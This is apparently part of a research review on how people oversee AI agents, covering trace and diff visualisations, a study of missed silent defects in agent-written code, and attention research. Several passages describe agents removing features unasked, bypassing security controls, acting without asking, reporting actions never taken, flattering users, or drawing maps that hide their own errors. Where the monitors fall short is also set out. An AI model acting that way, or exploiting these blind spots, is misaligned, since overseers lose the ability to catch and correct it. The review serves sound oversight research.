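VibeTrace colours the nodes for failed actions red, enlarges nodes for actions that took longer, and varies each node's opacity with the amount of text the language model processed. Twenty people tested the display on extracts from ten real coding sessions, answering one multiple-choice question about each extract. Some questions asked what the agent had done, and others asked where an error was or what had caused it. Each person saw half of the extracts in VibeTrace and half as ordinary terminal output. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, in an average of 44 seconds, and 76% with terminal output, in an average of 100 seconds.

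Finding the cause of an error is closer to an overseer's work than looking up a duration is. But participants read short extracts with a question attached, so they knew what to look for. The study doesn't show whether someone browsing a whole run would stop at the right place.

One user's project shows how the red marks help and where they fall short. He asked an agent to compare two ways of building a chat interface and present the results as a web page. The run split into two branches, and the second contained three red nodes. In the first, a search tool rejected a request because it had received too many, but later searches worked. The other two were failed attempts to save the agent's notes, by different methods. The underlying problem was that the agent had no permission to use the file-writing tool. The red marks led him to all three errors, including the harmless one, but he learned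 about the missing permission from the agent's closing summary.

Red means that an action failed to run, so a harmful action that runs without an error isn't marked. At step 23 of the invoice run, the accounting system would accept the new account number. The change is also quick and needs little text, so VibeTrace would presumably draw it as one of the smallest nodes in the run.

A user who finds a bad decision can go back to any earlier node and start a new branch there, as users of the spreadsheet agent PISTA could. One participant asked an agent for a web application that suggests meals, and the agent chose the colours and style without consulting him. He didn't want to repeat the earlier discussion of features, so he branched off just after it and told the agent to agree the design with him first. The new branch kept that discussion, and the agent asked him several questions before building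 anything. The rejected branch stayed on the screen in grey, so he could compare the two.

Yan and colleagues didn't measure whether branching leads to better results than starting again. The eight experienced users who tried the whole system gave it an average usability score of 85.9 out of 100, but this score doesn't measure the errors they caught. The users typically started from the conversation, then used the overview to find the part of the run they had a question about, rather than watching the trace continuously.

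### Options the agent set aside

Earlier studies of web agents found that people overlook what an agent failed to do, because a text trace has no entry for it. Atlas addresses part of this problem by putting the user's research goal at the root of a tree and adding a branch for each direction the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the agent's stated reason.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two of their own questions and reviewed a finished run for each question, one in Atlas and the other in a chat window beside a document viewer. The runs averaged 16 turns, with 22 options postponed and 6 ruled out. Participants then rated how well they could see what the agent had decided and why. The median rating was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window and document viewer, where higher was better.

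The chat log listed the same rejected options, so the improvement came from their arrangement. Eight participants used the branches as a list of ideas to try next. However, Suh and colleagues collected ratings rather than testing whether anyone found a mistake. Some participants found the two displays equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted one another or answered the research question.

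The tree can show only the options that the agent recorded, so an option it never considered has no branch. The overview may also group several recorded options into a single tile. Many important choices take up only part of a turn. In interviews before the system was built, one researcher described finding by accident that an agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. A tree with one node per turn would have the same shape with either sample size.

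### Judging a finished task from its workflow

The Trace2Flow study comes closest to measuring whether a graph helps people judge correctness. Wu and colleagues asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent's finished office tasks had been done successfully. Participants had a description of the situation, the request to the agent and the agent's output. In half of the 46 sessions, they could also open a flow chart of the agent's work.

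Each of the four tasks contained an error. In two, the request misstated what the user wanted, and in the other two, the agent failed to do what the request required.

| Error | How it appears in the flow chart | Caught without the chart | Caught with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request swapped the articles meant for Slack, a messaging service, with those meant for a spreadsheet | Arrows lead to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
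| The request left out a third sheet, for non-fiction books | The third branch is missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out repeats | An arrow is missing between two steps | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a job application as European | It doesn't appear | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| All sessions | | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

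The overall difference was statistically significant, though the numbers for each error are too small to compare closely. The pattern is still plausible, with the chart helping most when the error changed the data's route and least when someone had to read a job application and recognise that a place wasn't real.

The agent had failed every task, so a person who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Wu and Masson's confidence experiment had the reverse problem, because every response was correct. Some of the improvement could have come from the chart making people more suspicious. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 70% of the participants who found the misdirected articles or the missing sheet said the chart had helped them notice. People with the chart also remembered 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it.

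The chart gave people more information as well as a different layout. People without the chart saw a progress checklist and the final output, but not each step's inputs and outputs. A text log with the same details might also have helped, but the study didn't include one.

Accuracy varied widely with how people used the chart. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the request against the output, judged correctly in 11 of 13 sessions with the chart and 6 of 10 without it. People who looked at both the chart and the output but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions. The two who looked only at the chart were both wrong. Participants chose their own methods, so these differences may partly reflect that careful people both compare more and make fewer mistakes. One participant who was wrong had counted three applications and three rows in the results, "so I assumed it worked".

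### When the picture itself is wrong

A missing arrow, like the one in the customer reviews task, could mean that the agent ignored some data or that the software failed to draw the connection. Trace2Flow infers from the log, using a language model, how data passed between steps. Wu and colleagues refined it on the tasks they used in the study, so its accuracy on other tasks is unknown.

In *Graph of Trace*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used a second AI agent to draw a research agent's work as a graph while it proceeded, based on what the research agent reported. Across seven projects, experts judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 arrows to be correct. The second agent sometimes left out a link to an earlier step that the work depended on. After a long run, it also tended to attach a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like a sequence.

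These error rates are low, but a mistaken arrow looks like a correct one, so an overseer who finds something suspicious in a graph has to check the original record before blaming the agent. Graphectory Viewer avoids some of this risk because it applies fixed rules to logged commands, though the rules can still mislabel a command.

### Comparing a codebase before and after

Rasoi shows which parts of a program an agent changed, so the reader doesn't have to follow the run to find out. It uses the C4 model, a standard way of drawing software at four levels. The top level shows the whole system and the outside services it uses. The next three show its main applications and databases, the components inside each one, and the code.

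After each edit, Rasoi compares the new map with the previous one. It colours the parts and connections that were added, modified or removed, and gives a count of each. Suppose a developer asks for a confirmation email when a customer submits a catering order. She would expect changes to the order form and to notifications. If Rasoi also marks the payment module as modified, she has a reason to look there. Rasoi groups changes by their place in the system, whereas the semantic diff in PISTA groups them by the formula that produced them.

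Twelve developers used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. Several used it to check scope, meaning whether the agent had changed what they asked for and nothing else. One had requested a new visual feature for an educational website and saw that the agent had added one module and modified only the related ones. Another had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust. The count included "−1", although the developer hadn't asked for anything to be removed. The agent had removed a sound that warned users.

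A third developer had asked the agent to divide a portfolio website into new modules. Rasoi showed no new modules, even at the most detailed level. This made the developer suspicious before running the code, which turned out to be broken. The diff was useful because the developer had a specific expectation to compare it with. Someone who had asked the agent to "clean up the code" would have had no reason to expect new modules, so their absence would have meant little.

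Ten of the 12 developers agreed that Rasoi had made them more confident in their understanding of the code, while only two agreed that it had increased their trust in the agent. This is better for an overseer than the reverse if the confidence is justified, but Sahni and colleagues didn't test the developers' understanding. They also didn't compare Rasoi with an ordinary diff, which might have made some of these problems just as easy to find.

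### Defects that leave the structure unchanged

A structural diff can show that an agent changed only the intended module, but not whether the code inside it is right. If an agent writes "more than 100" where a discount should apply to "100 or more", the diff marks the module as modified, just as it would if the rule were correct. The same is true of a wrong tax rate, a weakened password check or a test that no longer tests anything.

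Rasoi also keeps the map readable by drawing only the primary modules and explicit connections, so a change to something smaller may not appear. This limited one developer who was moving a system from one database service to another and needed to see every function that still used the old one. It also limited another who wanted to know how changing one part of a physics simulation would affect later calculations. Both wanted more detail, but only about their own question, and a denser map of everything would have made their searches harder.

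Another weakness of the map as a check on the coding agent is that the agent draws it. Rasoi's instructions require the agent to describe the codebase in a structured file after each edit, and the software compares those files. If the agent wrongly believes that a module it created works, or leaves out one that it changed by mistake, the diff can repeat the error. Software that reads the modules and their connections directly from the code would give the developer evidence that depends less on the agent.

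In the invoice run, the agent changes data rather than code, so Rasoi's map would stay the same. The accountant could use a similar comparison of the accounting system, grouped by type of record and taken from the system's own data. She would expect a reconciliation to leave supplier records unchanged, so a line reading "supplier records: 1 modified" would stand out for the same reason as the developer's "−1", however many invoices the agent had processed.

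## Coding errors that reviewers look at and still accept

A diff can lead a reviewer to the right line of code, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the line is correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how often people do this successfully when an AI agent has written the code and nothing on the screen signals a fault. Each of the 36 participants did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. When the agent's code contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks (39%).

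### Code that passes its checks

Each task required one Python function, such as one to add up members' bills. Participants read the requirements and had the agent write the function. They could then read or edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before they could hand over the code, it had to pass hidden tests called pre-merge checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

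The researchers controlled the agent's first answer to each task. In each round of three tasks, one answer was correct. Another had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The third had a visible failure, such as returning an empty list. It failed the checks and came with a comment exposing the problem. The order varied between participants. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, then did three more tasks.

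| Task | Silent defect | Example that exposes it | Participants who fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in the same room | Merges back-to-back classes too | One class starts at the moment another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Leaves people out of every class after their first | A member checks into two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Find each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading in the log, not the latest | The log is out of order | 4 of 12 |
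| Build a waiting list without duplicates | Keeps a member's first request in the data, not the earliest | An earlier request appears later in the data | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separates them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

People most often missed a defect of one extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". Either symbol looks normal there, so a reader has to remember the rule about back-to-back classes to spot the error. Results for individual defects ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

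Dissanayake and colleagues write that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no rate. Participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so they had to deal with these failures. The visible defects were also much cruder than the silent ones, so the warning wasn't the only difference between them. The paper also doesn't report how often people wrongly suspected correct code.

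### Where the checking broke down

The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people rate themselves as having been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, such as running an example or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they fix the defect.

Participants did well on the behavioural measure, doing some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect. This often wasn't enough, and 43 defects remained.

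| What the participant did | Defects left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked only in general terms, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the billing task, rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal that the agent's code ignores refunds. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either, although the requirements mentioned cancellations. Testing a $50 charge with a $50 refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero and the code gives 50, but the participant would still have to realise that 50 is wrong.

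In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and they fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed only two defects without such evidence, at least one by reading the code. Choosing the right test therefore seems to be the main difficulty, although some participants may have thought of the right test because they already suspected the defect.

The researchers worked from logged actions, such as messages and test runs, so someone who silently read the code to check how it handled refunds could look as if she had made only a general check.

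### Confidence, pauses and gaze

In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.12 when they had left the defect in and 4.30 when they had fixed it. Participants then saw their first-round results, but their confidence in the second round was not a significantly better guide to whether they had fixed the defect. People who read a web agent's trace also felt sure of wrong answers.

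Self-ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they fixed the defect. They gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may itself have made them feel more thorough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time went to repairing the defect after they found it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, 62% compared with 43%. They may have been reading or thinking during these pauses, so an interface that treats a lack of typing as inattention could interrupt people when they are checking most carefully.

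Smart glasses recorded where participants looked. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of code review, defines a fixation as the eye staying still for more than 200 milliseconds, and treats it as a sign that the person is actively processing what they see. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people made fewer fixations per minute in tasks where they fixed the defect than in tasks where they didn't (147 compared with 167). The pattern reversed among the 16 people who had one success and one miss, so the overall difference may reflect who succeeded more than how people look when they succeed. Heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish successes from misses either.

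The gaze figures are averages over whole tasks, so they don't show whether a participant looked at the faulty line. The study therefore can't distinguish participants who never read the "<=" from those who read it and thought it was correct.

### Experience and a second attempt

More experienced programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, which matters because agents let them produce code they couldn't have written themselves.

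Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They did extra checking in more than 91% of tasks in each round, but recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first round and 54% in the second. The improvement remained significant after the researchers controlled for task difficulty.

Practice could explain the second-round figure, as could the results participants saw between rounds. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks and, after failing one, suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers rarely learn so quickly which of their approvals were mistakes, so the figure may be optimistic for ordinary work.

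### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure briefly restores scrutiny, and that one success is enough for that scrutiny to fade.

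The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 from only six. A test that accounted for this grouping gave p = 0.046. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 29% to 71% for the 24 tasks and 0.2% to 41% for the 11. One more success among the 11 would raise the p-value of Fisher's exact test on the counts from about 0.03 to 0.14.

The counts may also be off by one, though this wouldn't change the pattern. The paper gives an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that came after a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 rather than 13. Its Fisher's test result, p = 0.023, also matches 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24.

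A more serious difficulty is that participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If extra scrutiny simply wore off, the rate after an intervening success should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. That low rate therefore accounts for most of the contrast, and it could reflect the particular people or tasks in that small group. The difference remained significant after adjustment for task difficulty (p = 0.020), but six people are too few to rule out chance differences between individuals.

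The researchers call the result suggestive. It gives designers a reason to test reminders at different delays, but not to assume that an overseer's caution lasts for exactly one task.

### Looking without recognising

An overseer can miss a change entirely, as in the experiments on change blindness. She can also see it without recognising it as a fault, or run a test that exposes the fault and misread the result. For example, she might skip the line containing "<=", read it without thinking of back-to-back classes, or see two classes merged in the test output and assume that they should be.

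*Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews "looked but failed to see" errors, in which people fail to respond to something clearly visible. The name comes from research on road accidents, where drivers often insist that they looked but didn't see the motorcyclist. In one experiment, radiologists searched lung scans for small white nodules, and 83% failed to report a gorilla inserted into the image. Eye tracking showed that they almost always looked at or near it.

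Wolfe and colleagues attribute such errors to the way vision normally works. The eyes rest on one place for about a quarter of a second, which is too short to identify everything nearby, so attention selects a few items. The brain gathers evidence about each one until it identifies the item or gives up. The viewer still has a general impression of the whole scene, so she feels she has seen everything in it.

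Evidence that people can attend to a target and still miss it comes from searches for two kinds of target at once: specific objects, such as a particular shoe, and categories, such as any fruit. When the specific objects were much more common, people missed the category targets at seven times the rate. There was no reason to think they attended to the fruit less often. Recognising that a lemon is a fruit takes longer than recognising a familiar shoe, and people had learned to move on quickly.

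A reviewer looking for "anything wrong" is searching for a very broad category. Asking her whether the code keeps back-to-back classes separate gives her a more specific target. But a list of specific points could also encourage her to move too quickly past faults that aren't on it. Reviewing code is only loosely comparable to searching for a target, since understanding code takes reasoning as well as recognition.

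In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) tried to separate attention from judgment using AI-altered photographs. Fifty-nine people viewed 60 images online and judged whether AI had modified each one. The edits were small or large, and plausible or implausible. In one bedroom scene, for example, a cat or a toaster replaced the dog, or an ottoman or a surfboard replaced the bed.

People spent 60% of their viewing time on the edited area when it was large and 16% when it was small, but small edits attracted more attention relative to their size. Plausibility had no detectable effect on this relative measure. However, an implausible edit roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer and made people less likely to look at the edit and still miss it.

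Participants looked at the edit in 1,381 of 1,704 trials, but the analysis of correct answers includes only 841 trials. If those were all the correct answers, participants looked at the edit and still misjudged the picture in at least 540 trials.

Deng tracked gaze with ordinary webcams, which are imprecise, and the statistical model didn't fully allow for differences between individual images. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that people can look at an error without judging it to be one than it does for the exact size of either effect. A silent defect resembles a plausible edit, such as the cat on the bed. Making the defect more prominent would probably get more people to look at it, but they could still find it ordinary.

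The right remedy depends on why a reviewer missed the error. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) point out in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, a reply to Wolfe and colleagues, that some people see a thing and then forget it, or lack the confidence to report it. People who say they noticed nothing unusual can still do better than chance when asked whether the unexpected object was on the left or the right. A larger highlight would do little for these people. A direct question might get an answer from those who are hesitant, and a reminder could help those who forget.

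### Failures that users expect to miss

Users seem to recognise part of this problem. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. They then asked 73 experienced users to read short descriptions of five failures each and rate how serious each failure would be and how easy to notice.

People generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (Spearman's ρ = −0.61, where −1 would mean that the rankings by seriousness and by ease of noticing were exact opposites). The failures considered both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting actions the agent never took. Flattery, by contrast, is directly visible in the agent's replies.

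These ratings are people's expectations, not measurements of what they notice. Each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 raters, and some people may have considered a failure serious because it would be hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. That doesn't show that experience makes people better at noticing failures, because someone who missed a failure may not know it happened.

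Participants also had trouble remembering failures without help. When Mittal and colleagues asked for an example at the start, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific one, and together their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After participants read concrete descriptions, every kind was familiar to at least one of them. A reviewer told to "check for problems" may similarly fail to think of a risk that she would recognise if the interface named it.

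### From a highlighted line to a judgment

Highlighting is useful when the reviewer might not reach the faulty line. If she reads the line but doesn't know what it should do, she needs the requirement. If she knows the requirement but can't work out how the code behaves, she needs a test or a counterexample, an input that makes the code give the wrong result. She needs to see the expected answer beside the actual one to avoid misreading the test result.

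There is good evidence that naming a concern helps reviewers spot it, though someone has to know in advance which concern to name. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 people a code change to review and found that asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the vulnerabilities in that change. The instruction may have worked by changing what reviewers looked for, much as the sorting rule affected which changes people noticed in the brick experiments.

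Reviewers also need to check the requirements an AI writes, such as assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

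In one of the paper's examples, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. The assertion excludes pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing an item with itself. A reader can easily miss the difference, but the list "2, 2" makes it obvious, because the two numbers are as close as possible and the assertion still rejects the correct answer.

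Plain-English explanations didn't improve judgment overall. Poor explanations reduced accuracy compared with good ones and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no explanation. An agent's comment that a line "handles overlapping classes correctly" could therefore mislead reviewers, and the same agent may repeat its misunderstanding if asked to state the requirement. The display should take the requirement from the user's request where possible.

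The evidence on tests is more mixed. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who reviewed the tests first caught more defects in the tests but no more in the program itself. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), 18 novice programmers used either general AI tools or a tutor that recommended what to test without writing the tests. The tutor group spent more time developing tests and was more likely to run them and inspect the results, while the other group produced more tests, which generally covered more of the code. Running tests and inspecting the results is closer to what the successful participants did in the silent-defect study, but neither guarantees catching a fault.

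Software can also search for revealing examples. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that generates tests on which the old and new versions of a program behave differently. Its evaluation counts the code changes for which the tool exposes a difference, but doesn't measure whether reviewers then judge that difference correctly. A tool like this also needs an earlier version to compare with, which a newly written function doesn't have.

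A second reviewer can help when misses are partly random, as Wolfe and colleagues suggest. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) distinguishes random misses from ones that recur whenever a target appears in a particular place. If two independent reviewers each had the success rate of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them would fix the billing defect. The chance would be only 16% for the back-to-back classes, so a better example would probably help more there than another reviewer.

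For that defect, a display could highlight the comparison, quote the rule that back-to-back classes stay separate, and run the code on classes from 9:00 to 10:00 and from 10:00 to 11:00. It would show the expected result (two classes) beside the actual result (one class from 9:00 to 11:00). Dissanayake and colleagues similarly suggest highlighting untested requirements and helping users build and interpret tests, but they haven't tested these ideas.
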